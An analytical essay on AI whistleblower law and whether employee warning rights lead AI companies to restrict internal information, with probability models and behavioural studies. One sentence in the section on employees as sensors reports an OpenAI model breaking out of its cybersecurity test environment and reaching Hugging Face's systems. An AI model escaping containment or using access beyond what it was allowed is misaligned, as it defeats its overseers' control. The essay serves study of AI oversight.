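# Whether warning rights for employees push AI labs toward compartmentalizing information

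## What employees may report, to whom, and why their access to information matters

A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger inside it to someone with the power to act. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish employees for reporting certain matters to certain recipients, but rarely require anyone to report. California, New York and the European Union have laws that protect the staff of companies developing advanced AI in this way, to differing degrees, and the US Congress has considered a bill that would do so nationally.

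Some of this legislation creates a warning right, meaning a legal or contractual right to report a danger even if the danger breaks no law. Critics fear that this gives companies a reason to let fewer employees see worrying information, and to vet more strictly those who do, because those employees could take their concerns to a regulator. If companies did this, fewer employees would know enough to give the warnings the law protects.

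### Employees as sensors

An official who oversees an AI company has few direct sources of information about it and depends largely on documents that the company writes about itself. Employees can fill this gap because they run the evaluations (tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work) and see the incidents that happen during them. Some also sit in the meetings where managers decide whether a bad result should delay a release. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped to build a model have the information and expertise to recognise its risks.

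In their main example, which is hypothetical, a company trains a record-breaking model. A routine internal evaluation shows that a user who bypasses its safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, managers add safeguards that staff consider easy to circumvent, and publicly misdescribe the test results. Only employees who know the results can notice the discrepancy.

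In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, find it unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body. Insiders can also influence legislators without making a formal report. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people familiar with Senate negotiations told the news outlet Semafor in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill.

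### The Right to Warn letter

The demand for a warning right at AI companies grew out of a dispute over exit contracts. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. On 4 June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

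The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the size of the risks, but have only weak duties to share any of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements allow those employees to complain only to the company itself. The letter called on companies to accept four principles:

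1. A company should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and should not punish such criticism by withholding equity or other benefits already earned.
2. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take their concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
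4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, the signatories accepted, employees should try it first.

Saunders, one of the signatories, later wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that he took confidential information to mean anything non-public about the company, and trade secrets to mean the narrower class of technical knowledge that would let a rival copy its systems. On this reading, the third principle would let an employee reveal that managers had dismissed a safety concern, but not how the model works. The independent organisation might never publish details. It could announce only that it had received a number of confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a given issue.

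The signatories found ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that covers the conduct of Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to speak up could not count on that. Law also tends to lag behind new technology. Napster, the file-sharing service, started in 1999, and in 2005 courts were still deciding whether its successors were legal.

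### What the law protects in December 2026

California's law matters most because about two-thirds of the top 50 AI companies are based there, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that information reveals a violation of law may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employer may not retaliate or, under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), adopt any policy that prevents such a report. The section does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing, or anyone who warns of a danger that breaks no law.

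SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly protects employees who warn of dangers that break no law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Its analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, describes two tiers of protection.

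Every employee may report a breach of SB 53, such as a company's failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A large developer also breaches the law if it departs from its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. In these cases, employees serve as a check on documents that the company writes. A warning about a danger that breaks no law is protected only if it comes from a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the reporting employee and quarterly updates to the board.

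The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The danger in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably not qualify on either count, since a human directs the attacks and the damage runs to tens of millions. The employee would instead have to find a broken rule to report, such as a departure from the company's published framework.

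Which employees are covered is also unsettled. LawAI thinks the definition could be read broadly, to include anyone working on information security, or narrowly, to include only the safety staff who handle catastrophic risks. Companies assign these responsibilities, so they have some say in who holds the right.

New York's general whistleblower statute is broader and would protect the hypothetical employee much better. Section 740 of its Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, counts former employees and independent contractors as employees. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body about violations of law and about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with no threshold of fifty victims.

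New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds less for employees than its sponsors once planned. An earlier draft barred retaliation, according to *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (Whistleblower Network News). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million among the final provisions, but no rule against retaliation. Employees can still report critical safety incidents to a new state office, which must accept such reports from any member of the public, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe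 or illegal development practices*, 2026).

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. Starting on 2 August 2026, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 extends that protection to reports of breaches of its own rules. Transformer noted that the EU launched a secure reporting tool in late 2025. The tool belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The directive covers only reports of conduct that breaks a rule or defeats its purpose, so it does not create a general right to warn. It is more generous than California's law to people who go public, protecting some of them, mainly where earlier reports brought no adequate response or where the danger is imminent.

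The US *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, had not become law by the autumn of 2026. One reason his office gave for the bill, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, was that severance and nondisclosure agreements deter AI staff from approaching the government. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a responsible person inside the company, and no contract could waive this right. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that staff of outside organisations that test models would remain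 unprotected against the developer.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House approved its version of the bill in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a 50 to 46 vote, according to the watchdog group POGO. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Grassley's bill in mid-October. A month later, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a defence bill still in dispute over unrelated provisions. Until Congress acts, federal protection for private AI staff comes from laws written for other purposes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* mentions the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which may help employees of listed companies if they report securities fraud. Congress could also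 weaken state protections. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, and whether SB 53's staff protections survived would depend on the final wording.

### What the companies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that it offered few specific guarantees and noted that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic prepared its own policy for publication at the end of 2025, and OpenAI later revised its policy after what The Information called similar steps by Anthropic. Meta and Alphabet did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. A published policy lets staff see in advance where a concern would go, but it gives outsiders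 little evidence that the channel works unless the company also releases figures on its use and outcomes. OpenAI had not committed to releasing such figures when Transformer wrote.

### Reports, public disclosures and leaks

The law treats the disclosure of evaluation results differently depending on how they leave the company. An employee makes a protected external disclosure by sending them in confidence to a regulator under a statute that forbids retaliation. A public disclosure is any statement to the public about a risk. It need not contain confidential information, as when a former employee criticises a company's safety record on the basis of published documents. A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information to the press or public.

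Some leaks have legal protection, but many do not. The EU directive might protect an employee who gives the test results to a newspaper because a regulator ignored them. SB 53 does not explicitly protect that employee, even if the danger is imminent, and the federal bill would not cover disclosures to the media either. Saunders's moral view is similar to the EU's rule. He approves of an employee who uses the internal process, gets no answer within a 30-day deadline and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible, but he disapproves of one who skips the process and posts intellectual property online. The company may see less difference between the two, because in both cases an employee knew something and told an outsider.

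### The worry as a chain of claims

The fear that warning rights defeat themselves rests on four claims:

1. The right raises the company's exposure. Protected employees are likelier to speak, and a report to a regulator can bring an investigation or delay a release. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the ground that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.
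2. The company restricts information in response. It can do so by compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each employee sees only what their own work is judged to require, or by stricter security vetting, meaning checks on staff to find people who might steal or disclose information.
3. The informed group shrinks. These are the employees who know enough about a given danger to report it.
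4. The warning channel loses more than the right added. The channel is the whole route by which an employee's knowledge of a danger reaches someone outside management who can act on it. The right makes each informed employee readier to use it, and the restriction leaves fewer informed employees.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A company might feel exposed and still share test results widely, because its engineers can't fix problems they don't know about. It might cut access for hundreds of people who would never have understood the danger anyway, without shrinking the group that does understand it. It is hardest to show that exposure leads to restriction, because AI companies also keep information secret to prevent leaks to the press, stop spies from stealing their models, and protect technical ideas from competitors. A new access rule supports the worry only if the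 right to warn, beyond these other reasons, led the company to adopt it.

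## Why a company might tell fewer people once staff can warn outsiders

The argument that warning rights lead to secrecy dates back to the Right to Warn letter. In June 2024 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories they were making a serious error. *OpenAI #8*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reproduces the exchange that followed. Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary, but objected that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit. He thought such disclosures could themselves be dangerous, even if well meant. He would have accepted a narrower demand for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

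He based his prediction about access on trust. He wrote that staff at AI companies had always been free to talk publicly about the chance of catastrophe, and that company leaders had supported this as long as nobody shared confidential information. An employee who reserves the right to share it becomes a risk to colleagues, he argued. "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings," he wrote, if you announce that you will scuttle their launch, or disparage it later, whenever you feel morally obliged to.

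Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that companies need not respond by telling fewer people. Colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she could delay or stop the launch. They did not want to launch something with a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. She also welcomed Anthropic's anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its responsible scaling policy, the company's own safety framework.

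Askell's experience is good evidence that people with the power to block a launch can still be invited to meetings. It is weaker evidence about employees who might go to a regulator or a newspaper, because she was describing objections made inside the company, where her colleagues could answer them. Her colleagues also trusted her personally, whereas a legal right protects employees whether or not their colleagues trust them.

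Mowshowitz agreed with Askell that anyone who thinks a launch is dangerous should try to stop it in internal discussions, and that a company should want such a person present. But he set a much higher bar for breaking confidentiality. He supported the letter's first three principles but thought the fourth, on publishing confidential information after other processes fail, would do more harm than good. He argued that no promise not to retaliate would be credible and that the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He thought an employee should still disclose in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though he found it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people for it. He would have preferred a working company procedure, backed by a regulator that could take the information in confidence. SB 53 has since created something like this for covered employees.

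The signatories may have wanted much the same thing. Saunders described public disclosure as a fallback that nobody should ever use if the other processes are fair and responsive. In his example of a good process, an anonymous concern goes simultaneously to the whole board, a regulator and a technical expert in a government body without regulatory power. He considered it misuse for an employee to fill the reporting form with intellectual property unrelated to any concern in the hope that it would leak. Achiam's objection therefore applies more strongly to public disclosure than to protected external disclosure, which keeps the company's secrets from rivals and the public. But even with protected disclosure, a product manager who fears an investigation would still have some reason not to invite a safety researcher.

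### Access rules and missing invitations

Achiam predicted that product staff would stop inviting certain people, not that the company would adopt a new policy. Such informal exclusion is harder to observe than a formal access rule. When managers set a rule about which roles may open a document or see evaluation results, the rule leaves a record, and a regulator can ask why the company adopted it. Informal exclusion needs no decision by management. A colleague leaves someone off a calendar entry, or passes on the conclusion of a test without the figures, and the excluded person may never learn that there was a meeting.

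Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluation organisation METR after leaving OpenAI, described such pressures in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted. She said AI companies can be a little less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality policies more strictly against that person, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She ranked these informal powers among the biggest deterrents to criticism, along with confidentiality agreements and researchers' wish to be neutral experts.

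An access rule probably cuts off more people than informal exclusion does, but informal exclusion cuts off the people whom colleagues expect to object, who may also be the most likely to warn outsiders. Informal exclusion is also harder to challenge legally, because an employee who has not yet reported anything would struggle to prove that not being invited to a meeting was retaliation.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company calling their conduct a "breach of trust". The researchers deny wrongdoing. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside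 AI safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). The three said the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

OpenAI's stated reason closely resembles Achiam's condition from two years earlier. But the case is poor evidence about legal rights to warn. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations.

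### A model of the choice

A simple mathematical model with invented numbers can illustrate the company's incentive. Suppose a company knows of a danger in one of its AI models. Telling n employees brings a benefit V(n), because they can fix faults and catch mistakes. If anyone warns an outsider, the company loses L through an investigation, a delayed release or bad publicity. Each informed employee warns with probability q, independently of the others.

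All n employees stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one warning is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

and the company's expected payoff is

V(n) − L[1 − (1 − q)^n].

The physicist David Robert Grimes has used the same expression to argue that large conspiracies cannot last. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he used known scandals to estimate the chance of exposure. He reused the estimate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), giving it as about 8 in 100 million per conspirator per week, or 4 in a million per year. He chose a figure that favoured the conspirators so that his conclusion would hold even in their best case. The figure also includes accidental releases, and it does not indicate how often AI staff would use a legal right to warn.

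One more informed employee makes a difference only if the other n all stay silent, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n, and the new one warns, which happens with probability q. Telling that employee therefore adds

q(1 − q)^n L

to the company's expected loss. A warning right raises q, and this has opposite effects on the two parts of the expression. The new employee is likelier to warn, but it is also likelier that somebody else would have warned anyway. Differentiating with respect to q gives

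(1 − q)^(n−1) [1 − (n + 1)q] L

which is positive only while (n + 1)q is below 1. If each employee has a 1% chance of warning, a slightly stronger right makes it costlier to tell one more person only while the group, counting that person, is smaller than 100. In a larger group the company already has little hope of silence, and a higher q makes the additional person cheaper.

Suppose a warning would cost the company $100 million and a new law raises q, the chance that any one person who knows will warn outsiders, from 1% to 5%. The expected loss from telling an eleventh person rises from about $900,000 to $3 million, while the expected loss from telling a hundred-and-first falls from about $366,000 to $30,000. An increase in q of this size raises the expected loss from telling each person up to the fortieth and lowers it for each person after that.

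The model also implies that if each informed employee is worth about the same to the company, it does best to tell either the smallest number of people who can do the work or everyone. Each additional person adds less to the expected loss than the one before, so the first few add a lot and later ones add almost nothing. A company that gains by telling a fiftieth person therefore gains even more by telling a fifty-first, who brings the same benefit at a lower added risk. In practice, the benefit of each additional person also falls as more people know. If it falls faster than the added risk, a medium-sized group can be best, for instance when thirty specialists can help with the problem and nobody else can.

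The table shows the choice for a company with 1,000 employees, at least five of whom must know about the danger. The company gains $80,000 for each employee who knows, and a warning still costs it $100 million.

| Chance that each informed employee warns | Payoff if five know | Payoff if all 1,000 know | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.4 million | $70.5 million | Tell everyone |
| 1% | −$4.5 million | −$20.0 million | Tell five |
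| 5% | −$22.2 million | −$20.0 million | Tell everyone |

Raising q from 0.01% to 1% makes an open company secretive, and raising it further to 5% makes the company open again, because even a group of five is then quite likely to include someone who warns. On these numbers, a weak right encourages compartmentalization more than a strong one does. But the result depends on how much the company gains from sharing. If each informed employee were worth $50,000, the company would stay secretive until q passed about 13%.

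The model leaves out the company's ability to choose whom it tells. A company that can guess who is likely to warn outsiders will inform other people first, and it can use security vetting to hire fewer people who would ever do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats employees as one possible check on whether a party is keeping its promises, but warns of an extreme case in which compartmentalization and employee loyalty might together be enough for everyone involved to lie.

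It also assumes that all warnings harm a company equally, which probably exaggerates the effect of a legal right. Bullock and Arnold argue that the federal whistleblower bill respects trade secrets because it limits who may receive reports about dangers. A confidential report to a regulator should usually do a company less harm than a newspaper story. If the right leads some employees to go to a regulator instead of a newspaper, q may rise while the average loss falls, and the company could end up less exposed.

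There is some reason to expect such a switch. A journalist wrote in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with went to the media only after trying an official channel. Employees of AI companies also already talk to the press. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A company that already expects leaks on this scale has less to fear from a new legal right than one whose staff have always kept quiet.

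### Older theories of secrecy

Economists studied this trade-off in criminal organisations long before anyone proposed warning rights for AI staff. In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) asked how widely a gang should share information if sharing builds trust among members but makes them more vulnerable to the police. In their model, a member can tell another something incriminating about himself, such as his identity or whereabouts. The other member can then punish him for failing to cooperate, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But if the police catch the member who holds the information, they also catch the one who revealed it.

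The 2006 working version by Baccara and Bar-Isaac includes a simple example of a gang with four members. Suppose the police have a one in four chance of catching each member directly, and the gang loses 2 units for each capture and gains 1 for each member who shares information with someone. If A reveals himself to B, the gang's expected loss rises by 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 3/8, because the link matters only when the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. That is less than the gain of 1, so the gang benefits. Once A and B have revealed themselves to each other, the expected loss would rise by 21/32 if C joined them, because C would be exposed through both. It would rise by only 3/8 if C confided in D instead, so the gang does best as two separate pairs.

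When all members are equally easy to catch, the best structure is either no sharing or isolated pairs. When some are much harder to catch, the best structure can be a hierarchy in which the members most likely to be caught reveal themselves to the one or two least likely to be caught. The equivalent for an AI company would be to concentrate bad news among the people least likely to warn, perhaps senior executives with a lot of equity.

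Baccara and Bar-Isaac thought that legitimate firms might face a similar trade-off because of competition. A firm that shares information widely may work better internally, but rivals can then poach its well-informed staff. The paper's result about isolated pairs does not carry over to an AI company, because a gang member who has already confided in one person gains nothing by confiding in a second, while a second engineer who reads a test result may catch an error that the first one missed.

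In a December 2006 note on two of his essays, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange argued that leaks make the leaders of secretive or unjust organisations fearful, so they cut back on efficient internal communication. He thought such an organisation would then understand its surroundings less well and adapt more slowly, a loss he called a "secrecy tax". The essays, *State and Terrorist Conspiracies* (2006) and a companion piece, pictured the members of a conspiracy as nails in a board and their communications as twine between them, thicker where the messages matter more. The total thickness measures how well the group can plan and act together. Assange argued that if one of the two main American parties gave up phones, fax and email, it would promptly lose to the other.

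Assange welcomed this effect because he wanted unjust governments to fail and thought open ones would suffer less from leaks. In an AI company, the effect could be dangerous, since a company that communicates badly may miss faults in its models. But it also gives a company in close competition a strong reason not to restrict information too much. Assange offered no measurements, and a critic replying on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva doubted that leaks would have the effect he predicted.

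### What secrecy costs an AI company

In the choice model, a company that tells fewer people gives up part of V(n). It loses speed, because engineers who never hear that a safeguard failed may build on it or repeat an experiment that another team has already tried. It also loses accuracy, because a handful of people who misread a test have nobody to correct them. Askell's colleagues thought her judgement was worth the risk of a delayed launch. Saunders added that secrecy can damage a company's reputation, so it does better to let staff discuss small concerns openly than to cover them up and have the cover-up become the bigger story.

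How much secrecy slows a company down depends heavily on the kind of information. Engineers who train models need to share methods constantly, so restricting that knowledge would slow them down. But most of them can do their work without knowing that a model gave a tester useful advice about a biological weapon. A company could restrict that result to a small team and lose little speed, even though a regulator would want to know about it. An agent's escape from its test environment is harder to keep secret, since security, infrastructure and research staff may all need the details to prevent another. The loss of speed therefore probably discourages companies from hiding some dangers much more than others.

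### Fixing, reporting, writing and testing

A company can also respond to a warning right by removing the danger. In the table's example, a company that fixed the problem could tell all 1,000 employees and earn $80 million without fear of a warning. Compared with leaving the danger in place, the fix would be worth about $9.5 million at a q of 0.01%, about $84.5 million at 1%, and $100 million at 5%. A stronger right always makes fixing more attractive in this model, but the option of secrecy weakens the effect. If the fix cost $90 million and q were 1%, a company that had to keep everyone informed would pay for it, but one that could restrict the information to five people would not.

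A company might also respond by improving its internal reporting, which would help management hear of problems early. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative and campaigns for such systems, told Transformer that companies often improve their internal channels when countries pass whistleblower protections. An internal channel can also help a company police disclosure. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, staff can report violations of AI safety policy, but also unauthorised disclosures to third parties, such as leaks to the media.

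Reporting a concern internally can also go badly for the employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for sending OpenAI's board a memo about weak security after a major incident. When OpenAI later fired him, it cited a leak, but by his account it also told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. Mowshowitz, who summarised these claims, stressed that they were only one side of the story, though he had seen no denial from the company. Employees who believe such accounts may prefer to go straight to a regulator or say nothing.

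Staff can also write less down. If they discuss a worrying result only in conversation, an employee who wants to warn a regulator has less evidence to show, and engineers who join the project later can't read about it. Badly drafted laws can discourage companies from writing rules, too. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) criticised a draft California policy report that seemed to protect warnings about lawful dangers only when the company had broken its own policies. A law with that limit would give companies a reason not to adopt strong policies.

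The most harmful response would be to test less. Compartmentalization at least leaves a few people who know about a danger and could warn others, but if a company never runs an evaluation, it has no bad result to hide and even its managers don't learn of the danger. A company might also resist tests by outsiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) warns that companies could use a very generous whistleblower programme to justify refusing audits, and suggests that lawmakers may do better to expand such programmes gradually.

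## How much a smaller informed group weakens the warning channel

If n people know about a danger and each independently has a probability q of warning a regulator, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − (1 − q)^n. This formula can be used to compare the gain from a warning right, which raises q, with the loss from secrecy, which lowers n. Suppose 500 people know and each has a 0.1% chance of warning a regulator. The chance of at least one warning is about 39%. If a new right doubles q to 0.2%, the chance rises to about 63%. If the company then tells only 250 people, the chance falls back to about 39%, cancelling the gain. If the company tells only 100, the chance is about 18%, less than half of what it was before the right existed.

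When q is this small, the chance that everyone stays silent is almost exactly e^(−nq), which depends only on nq, the expected number of warnings. So the right helps on balance if it raises q by a larger factor than secrecy shrinks the group. Tripling q makes up for cutting the group to a third, but not to a quarter. This rule slightly understates the benefit of the right when q is larger. For example, raising q from 10% to 20% makes up for dividing the group by about 2.1.

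The effect of shrinking the informed group depends on the initial value of nq. If the company could expect five warnings, halving the group lowers the chance of hearing at least one from 99% to 92%. If it could expect half a warning, as in the example before the new right, halving the group lowers the chance from 39% to 22%. Secrecy therefore weakens the channel most when few people know and they are reluctant to speak.

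### How many know, and how likely they are to talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the core contributors and the total number of people listed in the papers that introduced three AI models in 2023 and 2024. These counts give a rough idea of n. The last two columns below apply the formula to them, assuming that each person listed knows about a danger and has a 0.2% chance of warning about it.

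| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a warning if the core know | Chance if all contributors know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 36% | 65% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 76% | 92% |

The companies define these categories differently, and the GPT-4 figures leave out Microsoft staff who helped with the infrastructure. The lists probably also omit product teams, suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres. But they include many people who would never see a particular test result, so the number of people who know about a given danger could be far smaller than the list.

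Some secrets have to be shared with many more people than others. A company that hid an entire data centre would have to involve builders, chip and energy suppliers, and staff in finance, procurement and law. If it misreported an evaluation, the people in a position to know would mostly be the researchers who worked on it and the managers who ordered or approved the deception. The informed group for an evaluation is therefore small even before the company compartmentalizes information.

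Estimating q is harder. Grimes derived his figure of 4 in a million per person per year from PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff knew the secret and that it had lasted six years. He got almost the same figure from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, by assuming that 6,700 people kept the secret for 25 years. But a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people assumed to have kept the secret for six years, gave a figure about 60 times higher. At the lowest estimate of q, a group can have about 2,500 members before its risk of exposure over five years passes 5%. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an error in his equations for groups that change in size, but the error does not affect results for groups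 of constant size, including the 2,500 figure.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an institution's headcount is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. To test the theory that the moon landings were a hoax, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. Hagen thinks that if there had been a hoax, only a few hundred of them might have been able to reveal it. The same objection applies to the estimate of q. If only 300 of the 30,000 NSA staff understood PRISM, Grimes's method gives a q of about 400 in a million per year instead of 4.

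Hagen also points out that Grimes estimated q from three secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Omitting those makes the estimate too high, while counting the whole staff makes it too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. Grimes acknowledged both problems but thought that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people are involved, not because their members are unusually discreet. If he is right, restricting access is an effective way to prevent warnings.

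Hagen, following the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, notes that the people who exposed the wrongdoing in his three cases had not taken part in it. Peter Buxtun, for example, learned of the Tuskegee study through his job elsewhere in the public health service. A strict need-to-know rule would cut off people like him first, because their own work doesn't require the information.

### Whether people speak up less when others know

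The formula assumes that each employee decides independently, but people may keep quiet because they expect a colleague to speak, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If each person's willingness to speak were inversely proportional to the group's size, nq would stay the same and a smaller group would be just as likely to produce a warning.

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which one player divides a pot of money and only some of the others know how big it is. These insiders can pay to reveal the size. About 60% did so when nobody else could. The share fell to 20% when a second insider could also reveal it and doing so would help only other people. If two insiders decide independently at that rate, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%, so the larger group is less likely to produce a warning. Choo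 and colleagues found no such drop when speaking up also served the insiders' own interests.

Something similar happens in workplaces. Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and colleagues surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. People were less willing to raise a problem with top management if they thought many colleagues knew about it, according to *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from Maryland Smith, the business school where the research began. This held even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe to speak, so a law against retaliation may do little about this cause of silence.

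Larger experiments suggest that people are less willing to volunteer in larger groups, but usually not by enough to cancel the advantage of numbers. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which 648 people played a game. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, standard game theory predicts that the chance of getting at least one volunteer falls from 65% in a group of three to 50% in a group of 100. In the experiment, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered at that cost, compared with 21% in a group of about 100. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer, while every group of 15 or more had at least one.

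Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found no effect of team size. They hired more than 2,000 people online to check comments for hate speech, then asked for volunteers to do another round. One volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra round had no purpose beyond the money. A warning about a dangerous model has such a purpose, but it could end someone's career, whereas these volunteers risked only a little of their time.

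Together, the experiments suggest that the break-even rule somewhat overstates the harm of a smaller group. Each person who remains informed may feel more responsible, which would make up for part of the loss.

Employees also share managers, lawyers and news, so they may all be willing to speak or all be afraid. This weakens the channel but makes the size of the group less important. Suppose there is an even chance that staff trust the regulator, and that each has a 0.4% chance of warning if they do and no chance if they don't. Average willingness is still 0.2%, but the chance that at least one of 500 people warns is 43%, compared with 63% if they decided independently. Halving the group lowers the 43% to 32%, a smaller drop than in the independent case.

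### Who stays in the group

Some people are also more willing to warn than others. Suppose that ten of the 500 people in the example each have a 5% chance of warning, and the other 490 each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one person warns is about 63%, as before. If the company excludes only those ten, the chance falls to 39%, the same as if it had removed half the group at random. If it keeps the ten and excludes 250 of the reluctant people, the chance is still 53%.

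A company can use this only if it can identify the ten. Some of the difference between people seems predictable. In a laboratory experiment, Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) found that a personality scale called Honesty-Humility strongly predicted who would blow the whistle. More altruistic people and those more aware of ethical issues were also more likely to report wrongdoing.

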